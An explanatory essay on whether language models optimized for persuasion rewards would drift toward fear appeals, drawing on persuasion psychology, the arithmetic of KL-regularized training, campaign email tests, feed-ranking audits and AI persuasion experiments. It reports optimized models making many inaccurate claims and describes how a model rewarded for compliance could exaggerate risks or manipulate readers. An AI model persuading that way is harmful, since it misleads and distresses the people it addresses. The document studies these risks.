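# Would language models optimized for persuasion drift toward fear appeals?

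## What a fear appeal is and how a persuasion reward selects messages

A fear appeal tries to get readers to act by describing a harm they face. Health agencies use fear appeals against smoking, political campaigns use them to win votes, and psychologists have studied them in experiments since the early 1950s. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write them too. Developers can train such a model on how its readers respond. Each time a reader signs a petition or books an appointment, the training makes messages like the one they read more probable. The question is whether this training would make the model drift toward fear appeals.

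One view is that language models optimized for persuasion would drift toward fear appeals, because fear gets people to act. Another is that they wouldn't, because facts and practical help get more people to act. A third is that it depends on what the training rewards. Few of the researchers whose findings are relevant have written about fear and optimization together, so each position is partly a reconstruction from work done for other purposes.

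### One request written four ways

Suppose a clinic wants people in their fifties to book a bowel cancer screening appointment. It could send any of these messages.

| Kind of message | Text |
|---|---|
| Fear appeal with efficacy information | "Bowel cancer can grow for years without symptoms, and found late it often kills. At your age you are at risk. Screening can find it early, when treatment usually works. Booking takes two minutes: call the number below." |
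| Fear appeal without efficacy information | "Bowel cancer can grow for years without symptoms, and found late it often kills. At your age you are at risk. Book a screening appointment." |
| Loss frame | "If you let this invitation lapse, you lose your place in this year's free screening round." |
| Plain information | "Bowel screening is open to people aged 50 to 74. The clinic has appointments on weekdays from 8 to 6. To book, call the number below." |

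Both fear appeals contain a threat, which covers how bad the harm is (severity) and how likely it is to strike the reader (susceptibility). "Often kills" conveys severity, and "at your age you are at risk" conveys susceptibility. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples, illustrates susceptibility with two breast cancer messages. Both state that one woman in fourteen will develop the disease, but only the high-susceptibility version adds that the reader runs that risk herself.

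Efficacy information is the part of a fear appeal that says the recommended action works and that the reader can carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) divides it into response efficacy, which concerns the action ("screening can find it early"), and self-efficacy, which concerns the reader ("booking takes two minutes"). The paper counts practical instructions as self-efficacy information, so the phone number and opening hours in the plain message qualify even though that message contains no threat. It also distinguishes messages that leave efficacy out from those that undermine it, such as an experimental text telling women that breast self-exams are difficult to do.

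Some definitions of a fear appeal include a remedy as well as a threat. For example, *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of college students, defines fear appeals as messages that present a significant threat and recommend effective action against it.

The version without efficacy information would not qualify under that definition. The wider definition is more useful here because training might add efficacy information to frightening messages or remove it, and the narrower definition would hide that difference.

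A loss frame is wording that states what the reader loses by not acting. Tannenbaum and colleagues reasonably call fear appeals loss-framed, since a threat describes a harm that could follow from not acting. But not every loss frame is a fear appeal. A warning that the reader will lose a place in a screening round, for example, need not frighten anyone. In *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages*, O'Keefe and Jensen (2009) pooled 53 studies of messages about detecting disease and found loss frames only slightly more persuasive than wording about the benefits of acting, with a correlation of 0.04.

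All these definitions depend on what the text contains, regardless of what the reader feels. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues for this approach with a comparison to message length. If readers didn't notice that one message was longer than another, no one would conclude that the researcher had miscounted the words. Likewise, a description of death from cancer is in the message whether or not it alarms a particular reader. The distinction matters because only 71 of the 248 studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled measured fear directly. A fear cue is therefore a passage that a human or automated rater marks as an appeal to fear.

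### What fear is not

Several other kinds of pressure can look like fear. General negativity is a gloomy or critical tone that describes no harm to the reader, as in "this region's screening rates are a disgrace". False urgency invents a deadline, as in "only three appointments left" when the clinic has hundreds. Guilt focuses on the reader's own conduct, as in "your daughter worries, and you keep putting this off". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, treats fear, guilt and false urgency as separate cues.

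Anticipated regret is the hardest to separate from fear appeals. A reader told to "Imagine how you would feel next year, knowing you could have gone" has to predict a feeling, and the regret makes sense only if something bad has happened. A workable rule is to mark a fear cue only where the text also describes the harm. Bigsby and Albarracín draw a similar boundary, noting that an earlier meta-analysis did not deal exclusively with fear appeals because it also covered anticipated emotion, among other things.

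Inventing deadlines would also be a problem in a model, but a separate one from drifting toward fear appeals. A rater who counted invented deadlines as fear appeals would report a drift that had not happened.

### How developers optimize a model for persuasion

Optimizing a language model for persuasion means training it to increase a persuasion reward, a number computed from people's responses or from a prediction of them. The reward can be based on compliance, meaning that the reader does the requested act, such as signing, donating or attending. Compliance differs from agreement. A reader can agree with every line of the clinic's letter and never call, or book an appointment while resenting the letter. Strong resentment of this kind is called reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people feel a message threatens their freedom to choose.

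To compare the methods, suppose 10% of an untrained model's screening messages contain a fear cue. Of the people who read those messages, 22% book a screening, compared with 20% of those who read the others.

Prompting takes fewer resources than the other methods and leaves the model unchanged. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. The researchers instructed the models to use particular strategies, from storytelling to fact-heavy argument, or simply to be as persuasive as they could. Prompting of this kind selects for results only if someone compares several prompts and keeps the most persuasive one.

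The same team also trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how people will respond, on 56,283 conversations. At each turn the persuading model wrote 12 drafts, or 20 in a later study, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would shift opinion most. In the clinic example, the chance that at least one of 12 drafts contains a fear cue is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. If the reward model always ranked a frightening draft first, 72% of the chosen replies would contain a fear cue. A real reward model also scores everything else in a draft, and a better argument will often outweigh a two-point edge, so the share would probably be well below 72%.

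Fine-tuning on the winning drafts changes the model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. For the clinic, the winners are the messages that led to a booking. If 10% of messages use fear, and 22% of those lead to a booking compared with 20% of the rest, fear messages make up 10.9% of the winners (0.10 × 0.22 ÷ (0.10 × 0.22 + 0.90 × 0.20)). A model that copied the winners faithfully would raise its share of fear messages from 10% to 10.9%, and each further cycle would multiply the odds of a fear message by 1.1. In the political experiments, imitation did not reliably increase persuasion, while choosing among drafts increased it by 2.3 percentage points on the open-source models.

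In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes a message, an audience responds, the trainers turn the response into a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring messages become more probable. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, did this with a simulated audience, in which language models replace human readers. A small Llama model argued for a claim, a larger Llama model stated its position on a seven-point scale, and the reward depended on how far that position had moved toward the claim.

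Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a model that maximizes the reward alone puts all probability on the single highest-scoring message, or on several if they tie. If one frightening letter scored even slightly higher than every other, the clinic would send only that letter. Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty also keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score, and away from odd messages that exploit the reward model's errors.

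### The selection formula

With the penalty in place, the trainers maximize the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

new probability of a message ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. Let r be a message's reward, p its new probability and q its old one. At the optimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each p is zero, so r − β(log(p/q) + 1) + λ = 0, where λ is a constant that keeps the sum of the new probabilities at 1. Rearranging gives log p = log q + r/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution,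 and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory to language models, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

If β is 0.01 for the clinic, the reward difference between the two kinds of message is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02, and dividing it by β gives 2. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a fear message by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.11 (10 to 90) to 0.82, which is a share of about 45%. If fear messages instead do two points worse than the rest, training divides the odds by 7.4 and their share falls to about 1.5%.

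| Strength of penalty (β) | Fear does 2 points better | No difference | Fear does 2 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 45% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.001 | over 99.9% | 10% | almost 0% |

The sign of a small difference in reward determines which way the model drifts, and β determines how far. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for yes-or-no rewards, such as compliance. As β shrinks, any advantage in the success rate eventually outweighs closeness to the original model.

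When the fear share rises from 10% to 45%, overall bookings rise only from 20.2% to 20.9%, so a clinic that tracks only its booking rate might hardly notice that its letters had changed. The shift still raises the net score. The divergence is about 0.41, which at β = 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.4 points, less than the 0.7-point gain in bookings. Going all the way to 100% would bring bookings to 22%, but the penalty would be 2.3 points and the net score would fall below where it began.

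Real training runs use penalties in this range. Cheng and You set the coefficient to 0.001, and *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports 0.01 for a model rewarded for accuracy about beliefs. These values do not transfer directly to the clinic, because the effect of β depends on the units of the reward. A one-point change on a seven-point scale is a much larger number than a difference of two percentage points in a booking rate.

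The example also assumes that every fear message does equally well. If half of them instead got 22% compliance and half got 18%, while all other messages got 20%, fear would have no advantage on average. Its share would still rise to about 29%, because the exponential raises the weight of the better half more than it lowers the weight of the worse half. The sign rule is therefore reliable only when messages of each kind perform alike.

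Training also does not necessarily reach the solution that the formula describes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. A short run might leave the clinic's model at 20%. The reward may also be wrong. An experimenter would need roughly 6,500 readers for each kind of message to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 22%. If a reward model overrates frightening messages by two points, the error changes the formula's result exactly as a real effect on readers would.

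### What would count as drift

Drift is the increase that training causes in the share of a model's messages that contain fear cues, with topics held constant. To measure it, a researcher would give the same requests to the model before and after training, mix the outputs, and have raters mark fear cues without knowing which version wrote each message. In the worked example, the drift is 35 percentage points.

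A test of drift should hold the topics fixed because some subjects invite fear more than others. A model that moves from selling museum memberships to promoting cancer screening will write more about death even if its habits haven't changed. The test should also keep the instructions fixed and vary only the training. Akbulut and colleagues offer a partial template, though they vary the instructions, comparing how often a model uses manipulative cues when they tell it to and when they give it only a goal. The test should also record how severe the described harms are, because a model could make its fear messages more lurid without writing a larger share of them.

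A rise in that share is not necessarily a fault. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason. A warning about a true, serious and avoidable risk can be rational persuasion even if it frightens people. The clinic's fear appeal with efficacy information is warranted if the risk is as large as the letter implies and screening helps. If the untrained model left out such risks, more fear cues could be an improvement. Raters would therefore need to check each warning against the evidence as well as count it, and report the share of unwarranted warnings separately.

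## The case that optimization would favour fear

The case for drift combines a finding from psychology with the arithmetic of training. It has four premises:

1. Fear appeals raise compliance on average.
2. Threats are cheap to write for almost any topic.
3. The persuasion reward subtracts nothing for the distress that a message causes.
4. Training amplifies small advantages.

If all four hold, training on compliance will raise the share of messages with fear cues, even if no developer wants to frighten anyone.

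The evidence that fear appeals work comes mostly from meta-analyses such as that of Tannenbaum and colleagues, which found a positive average effect.

The ease of writing threats matters because a kind of message that the untrained model rarely writes stays rare unless its advantage is large. If the clinic's model had started with fear cues in 0.1% of its messages instead of 10%, the two-point advantage that raised their share to 45% would have raised it only to 0.7%. Threats probably start well above 0.1%, because writing them takes so little knowledge. A petition for a cycle lane can mention a child hit by a lorry, and a reminder to update a phone can mention an emptied bank account. A useful fact, such as the number of collisions on that street last year, takes some research. Threats are harder to write for something like a museum's late opening, where there is little to fear and readers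 might laugh at an invented danger.

If the clinic counts only bookings, a patient who books after a sleepless night adds as much to the model's reward as one who books calmly. Distress lowers the reward only when it stops people from booking, or when the clinic also counts something else that distress affects, such as complaints.

The most secure premise is that optimization amplifies whatever works best, since this follows from the selection formula. But optimization would also favour reassuring letters if those worked better.

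The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that fear raises compliance, which determines the direction of the drift. It needs a stronger version of that claim than the meta-analyses provide. Experiments usually compare a fear appeal with a milder message on the same subject, or with no message. Training compares it with everything else the model can write, including jokes, flattery and practical information such as opening hours. A fear appeal could persuade more people than a milder message but fewer than a friendly two-line reminder.

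### Fundraisers who tested alarm

Political fundraisers were choosing messages by how people responded to them long before language models could write them. According to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign had 20 writers drafting fundraising emails and tested as many as 18 versions before sending the winner to tens of millions of subscribers. This resembles generating a dozen drafts with a language model and selecting one with a reward model, except that the campaign used the responses of real donors to score the drafts.

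The best-known test took place on 26 June 2012, when the campaign tried different subject lines on small groups of supporters. ABC News' *Odd Obama Email Subject Lines Drew Huge Cash* (2012) and Franz, in *President Obama's victories in … email campaigning?*, give these figures:

| Subject line | Projected donations |
|---|---|
| I will be outspent | $2,540,866 |
| Michelle time | $604,813 |
| Thankful every day | $545,486 |
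| The one thing the polls got right… | $403,603 |

ABC News describes its figures as money raised, but Franz explains that the campaign estimated them from small test batches. The campaign then sent the winning line to the full list and raised about $2.6 million, so the estimate was good, at least for that line.

Harvard's *Crunching data in the campaign cave* reports a talk about this test by Michelangelo D'Agostino, a physicist on the campaign's data team. The two most successful lines, "I will be outspent" and "Some scary numbers", both played on supporters' anxieties, while "Change" and "Thankful every day" lost. "Uglier things tended to work better," D'Agostino said. He may have been talking partly about looks, because when Amelia Showalter, the campaign's director of digital analytics, talked to Businessweek about ugly winners, the examples were giant fonts and yellow highlighting.

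This is the best single piece of evidence for the case, because people gave real money and the gap was large. But the test compared only subject lines, and the text underneath was the same each time. ProPublica's *I will be outspent* (2012), an archived copy of the email, warns supporters that "we can't be outspent 10 to 1 and still win". It also tells them that the campaign can win with less money than its opponents, which is efficacy information, and offers a chance to have dinner with the Obamas if they enter that day. The test therefore shows that an alarming subject line raised more money from this text, not that an alarming text would beat a cheerful one. The harm was also a political defeat, which supporters would have shared with half the country, so it fits the definition of a fear appeal only loosely.

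The campaign evidently liked the theme. ProPublica's archive has two follow-ups, *How we handle being outspent* (2012), sent four days later, and *What it means to be outspent* (2012), sent in July. In September the campaign announced in another email (ProPublica, 2012) that it had raised more than its opponents in August, but even then it added that outside groups were still far ahead.

Later campaigns kept testing their emails. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023) analyzed more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 US election cycle for six tactics that get people to open an email. Three deceive people through the email's interface, for example with a sender line that makes the message look like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used these 5% of the time. The other three, which include sensationalist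 clickbait, rely on curiosity and pressure, and the median active sender used them 37% of the time. Emails collected in different parts of the country also showed that senders refine their tactics through A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of recipients. Blue State, a fundraising agency, likewise writes that such tactics are often there "by design".

The study did not measure fear itself, though, and a subject line can alarm people without describing any harm to them. Michigan Public (2015) gives the example of an email from Ted Cruz's presidential campaign with the subject line "Dropping out". The email was about a rival, Bobby Jindal, who had run short of funds. Training a model to get emails opened might well produce tricks like this, but they would not count as drift toward fear appeals.

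### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

Twitter's ranking algorithm selected messages without human editors. In 2023 it predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, and used the predictions to decide what each user saw. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 users recruited in February 2023. For each user, the study compared the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This controlled for users' choices of whom to follow. The users then rated the two sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

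The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary from tweet to tweet.

| What users rated | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anxiety in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own anxiety | +0.12 |
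| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |

Anxiety is the closest of these to fear. The algorithm amplified it only about half as much as anger, and for political tweets alone the difference in anger rose to 0.75. An anxious tweet is also not necessarily a fear appeal, since someone who tweets that they are worried about an exam isn't warning anybody.

The audit supports the premise about distress more directly. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the algorithm would make readers less angry and anxious. They reasoned that platforms test how ranking changes affect whether users return, and that happier users should return more. Instead, readers became angrier and more anxious. So a company can track whether its users come back and still have a feed that upsets them. Users also wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations, although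 Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform.

A newer audit of the same platform, now X, suggests one way this can happen. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. The accounts they followed tended to share their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify posts that expressed other values, with an average correlation of −0.15. Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible, because people often reply in order to argue, and the platform can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They have not yet tested this explanation causally. A similar problem could arise elsewhere. If a clinic counted every phone call as a success, it would also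 reward its model for calls from people furious about the letter.

### Fear words lowered clicks

The largest set of experiments counts against the case. Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait in the early 2010s, routinely tested several headlines for the same story. Editors commonly had to propose 25, and the site showed each visitor one of the most promising at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views.

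In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by about 1%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so an additional negative word brought in roughly three more clicks per 10,000 views.

The researchers then used a dictionary of emotional words to separate fear, anger, sadness and joy. An increase of one standard deviation in sadness words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%. The same increase lowered the odds by 0.7% for fear words and 0.9% for joy words, and had no clear effect for anger words. Before seeing these data, Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear words would raise clicks, but fear words lowered them even when the researchers controlled for story topic.

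A model trained on these clicks would learn to use slightly fewer fear words, but the effect would be very weak. A drop of 0.7% in a click rate of 1.39% is about one click per 10,000 views. If each click earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.01, the selection formula multiplies the odds of such a headline by 0.99. The premise that training amplifies small advantages therefore holds only for advantages large enough relative to β, and this also applies to the extra clicks from negative words.

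Defenders of the case can point out, as Robertson and colleagues do, that much of the earlier work linking fear to engagement measured sharing, which is public, whereas people click in private and may have different motives. The dictionary also counts words rather than threats. A headline about frightened refugees contains a fear word but describes no harm to the reader, and a headline can describe a threat to the reader without using any word on the list. In one of Upworthy's experiments, a headline about imagining being raped at work and having a boss who tried to silence you had a click rate of 0.92%, compared with 0.21% for an alternative requesting 12 minutes from anyone who supports the troops. But those two headlines differ in many other ways, and one pair can't outweigh thousands of experiments. These answers make the Upworthy result less damaging to the case, but the result still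 doesn't support it.

Anger has a better record than fear in politics, too. *Emotions, Campaigns, and Political Participation* (2012) used two experiments to study anger, sadness, fear and enthusiasm in campaign messages, and found that anger mobilizes people. Lawall, Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Negative political identities and costly political action*, ran a field experiment with about 90,000 supporters of a British party during the 2019 election. Emails that appealed to a shared dislike of the other side brought in more donations than positive emails about the supporters' own side. When the dislike concerned an issue rather than a rival party, recipients were 15% more likely to donate than supporters who got no email. The total donated did not rise significantly, apparently because the emails did not affect people who had previously given large sums. A model rewarded for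 the number of donors could learn from such results to write hostile emails that do not appeal to fear.

### Did the fundraisers settle on alarm?

Defenders of this view can reply that headlines are the wrong comparison because clicking on one requires no commitment. Giving money is real compliance, and the people who optimized their messages for it ended up sending alarming ones.

Donations are better evidence than clicks, but small ones still don't cost much. The Obama campaign asked for $3 or more in its July email. Someone who gives $3 after an alarming message might still put off a bowel cancer test, which takes more time and could bring bad news.

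The fundraisers used alarm but did not settle on it. Toby Fallsgraff, the Obama campaign's email director, told Businessweek that the best subject line of the campaign was probably "Hey". A casual tone usually worked best, and mild swearing did well. None of these successes lasted, because the novelty wore off and the team had to test again. A model that kept training on fresh responses might go through similar cycles, using more alarm while it was new to readers and less once they tired of it. A researcher who measured drift during one phase could easily mistake it for the final result.

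A common tactic may also be ineffective. Mummalaneni, Wang and Isaac (2024), in *Email Campaigns That Suit the Candidate*, matched 764 emails from 19 candidates in the 2020 Democratic primary with records of daily donations. They used word lists to score the emails on 14 characteristics, including risk, vulnerability and mortality. None of the 14 raised donations for all four leading candidates. Elizabeth Warren, for example, raised more with language about vulnerability and less with language about mortality, while Joe Biden raised less with language about vulnerability. The study covers only one month and is not an experiment, so other events could explain some of the differences.

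Mummalaneni and colleagues also found that candidates were not already using the language that worked best for them, and that departing from a campaign's usual style often raised more money. This weakens the historical argument, which assumes that campaigns had learned what works. *The nature and impact of emotional content in congressional candidate emails* used real campaign emails from 2018 and found little evidence that their emotional content influenced citizens. Fundraisers may write alarming emails partly because they copy one another. A language model that could test far more variants might stop using alarm, or it might find effective frightening messages that fundraisers had missed.

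Competition between senders provides a stronger argument that optimization would favour fear. In *Influence of competing organisational appeals on individual donations*, Klar and Piston found that when organizations competed for the same donors, negative emotional appeals did not increase total donations but did increase the share that went to the organization making the appeal. When two organizations both made such appeals, the effects cancelled out. A persuasion reward normally counts only donations to the sender, so each sender could gain from alarming people even though the charities as a group gained nothing. Klar and Piston's definition of negative emotion includes anger as well as anxiety and threat, so fear may not explain the whole effect.

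Fundraising also shows how a reward can miss harm that takes years to appear. Fallsgraff told Businessweek that the data showed no negative consequences from sending more emails, then conceded that they irritated some people, including the director's own father. Donald Trump's later campaigns may have sent too many. Newkey-Burden reports in *'Do not ignore'* that Trump sent so many requests for money after losing the 2020 election that Republican consultants warned the mailing lists could become useless. Small donations to Trump's committees fell from a record $626.6 million in 2020 to $51 million a few years later. Donations usually fall after a presidential election, but $51 million was also less than half of the $119 million the committees raised in 2019. The consultants were worried about the number of messages, not about fear, but a reward based on what each email raises in its first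 few days would still have missed the damage.

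## The case that optimization would favour information and planning instead

Campaign writers have to look up any fact they want to use, so alarming messages are quicker to write. Language models do not have this limit. In experiments published in 2026, they made about six checkable claims per reply, with a delay of less than a second.

Models have persuaded people by supplying facts about the issue, concrete plans for acting, and evidence that acting helps. If these work better than threats, and a model already writes them easily, training on people's responses would make them more common and leave fear appeals rare. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, contrasts campaigns, which have long tried to trigger emotions such as fear and anger, with chatbots, which move opinion with dense factual claims. However, the chatbot experiments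 did not compare factual claims with fear appeals.

### Training for persuasion added facts

Much of the evidence comes from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

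The researchers compared eight prompts. The one that asked for facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best prompt beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

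Further training had a larger effect in the best case. Hackenburg and colleagues define persuasion post-training as training a model that can already hold a conversation with the sole aim of making it more persuasive. They tried training the model to imitate successful conversations, using a reward model to choose among drafts, and combining the two.

Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, but most gains were smaller. When the reward model chose its replies, a small Llama model's effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The effect of commercial models rose by only 0.6 points from 9.8, possibly because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

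To find out what the persuasive conversations had in common, the team used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count checkable claims. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models whose developers had trained them for conversation.

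When the reward model, which was trained only to predict persuasion, chose the Llama models' replies, their conversations contained 1.15 more claims on average. This result is less prominent but more relevant to drift, because it is the closest the experiments come to showing that optimizing for persuasion leads to more use of facts without instructions to use them.

At 0.3 points per claim, however, 1.15 claims would add only about 0.35 points, while the reward model's choices added 2.3 points. If that rate applies here, about 85% of the gain came from something other than the number of claims. The chosen replies may have had better claims, a warmer tone or more warnings, and counting claims cannot distinguish between these explanations.

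The design also restricted the search, because the reward model compared only drafts written under the same prompt. If the prompt called for storytelling, the model could select the best story but couldn't switch to a draft based on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across prompts would work better. Since the information prompt moved opinion most, choosing across prompts would probably have favoured facts, at least among the strategies tested.

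### The effect of sheer quantity

In a later set of experiments that tested quantity more directly, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared language models with competitive and professional persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were given paid time to research them. The models still moved opinion further. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this training, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

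The AI normally replied almost at once, with messages averaging 294 words. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, roughly matching how the debaters wrote. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

When the AI's messages were shortened, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. The number of claims was also more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Facts are therefore a good explanation for the AI's lead, though shorter messages also left less room for stories or flattery.

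Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada, a model arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 points. A model told to avoid facts and evidence raised it by only 2.5 points. This restriction made no significant difference to vote choice for Mark Carney or for either candidate in the Polish experiment.

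Lin and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded with relevant facts and evidence instead of sophisticated psychological techniques. However, the standard prompt in the American and Canadian experiments had told the models to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". A model following that instruction would avoid frightening people even if fear worked better. The result shows that facts can persuade voters, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do if its training rewarded votes and its prompt didn't specify a method.

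### A fact can also be a threat

The claims that made models persuasive were often wrong. Across the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of claims as accurate, but accuracy fell under several of the conditions that increased persuasion:

| Change | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o (March 2025) for information instead of another strategy | 62%, compared with 78% |
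| Asking GPT-4.5 for information, second study | 56%, compared with 70% |
| Asking GPT-4.5 for information, third study | 72%, compared with 82% |
| Letting the reward model choose the Llama models' replies | 2.2 points lower |

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Opinion would move by 15.9 points, and the model would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

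The persuasion does not seem to have come from false claims. When the team told a large Llama model to fabricate information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims, though it may not put the model at a disadvantage. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

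These results weaken the contrast between information and fear. A threat is usually a claim about the world, and many threats can be checked. A sentence that gives a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer counts as information in these studies, and so would the same sentence with the risk doubled. The studies count facts about dangers together with facts about remedies, costs and opening hours. On a subject such as bowel cancer, where many of the relevant facts are alarming, a model that learned to include more claims could therefore write more fear appeals. It might also exaggerate the risk, and readers who could not spot the exaggeration would not lower its reward.

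### From opinions to signatures

The evidence so far concerns what people think or say they would do. A clinic that rewards its model for bookings wants to change what people actually do, and that may take different messages.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured both. In the first of two studies, in September 2025, 8,000 British adults talked with one of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most talked about a real petition, on subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs, while the control group talked about something neutral, such as recycling. To sign, participants then had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and the researchers counted only those who finished every step.

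The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organization 4.9 points more of a bonus they had earned, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave money with it when they could switch to another charity. The second study, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants, and its conversations raised signing by 19.7 points. It also used partly different petitions, and prompts designed to get people to act, so the difference between the two studies does not show that models improved by seven points in six months.

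The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, as they should have if facts produced signatures in the way they change opinions. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second, neither significantly different from zero. In the first study, the prompt that asked for facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. Opinions also moved further in the conditions where people said they had learned more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies, while the corresponding correlations for signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

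Eight strategies are too few to show that effects on opinions and actions are unrelated. By the standard formula, an observed correlation of 0.18 among eight points is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8, and even with 15 conditions the range is about −0.5 to 0.5. A better reason to separate opinions from actions is that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Someone who already agrees has little need for another argument and may only need a reason to sign now.

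### Eight strategies compared

The second study randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each persuasive conversation, with about 1,000 people for each.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Rise in signing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Use any of the strategies below, or none | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a specific pledge | 20.6 |
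| Identity labelling | Treat the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did not act | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact efficacy | Show how individual actions lead to measurable results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

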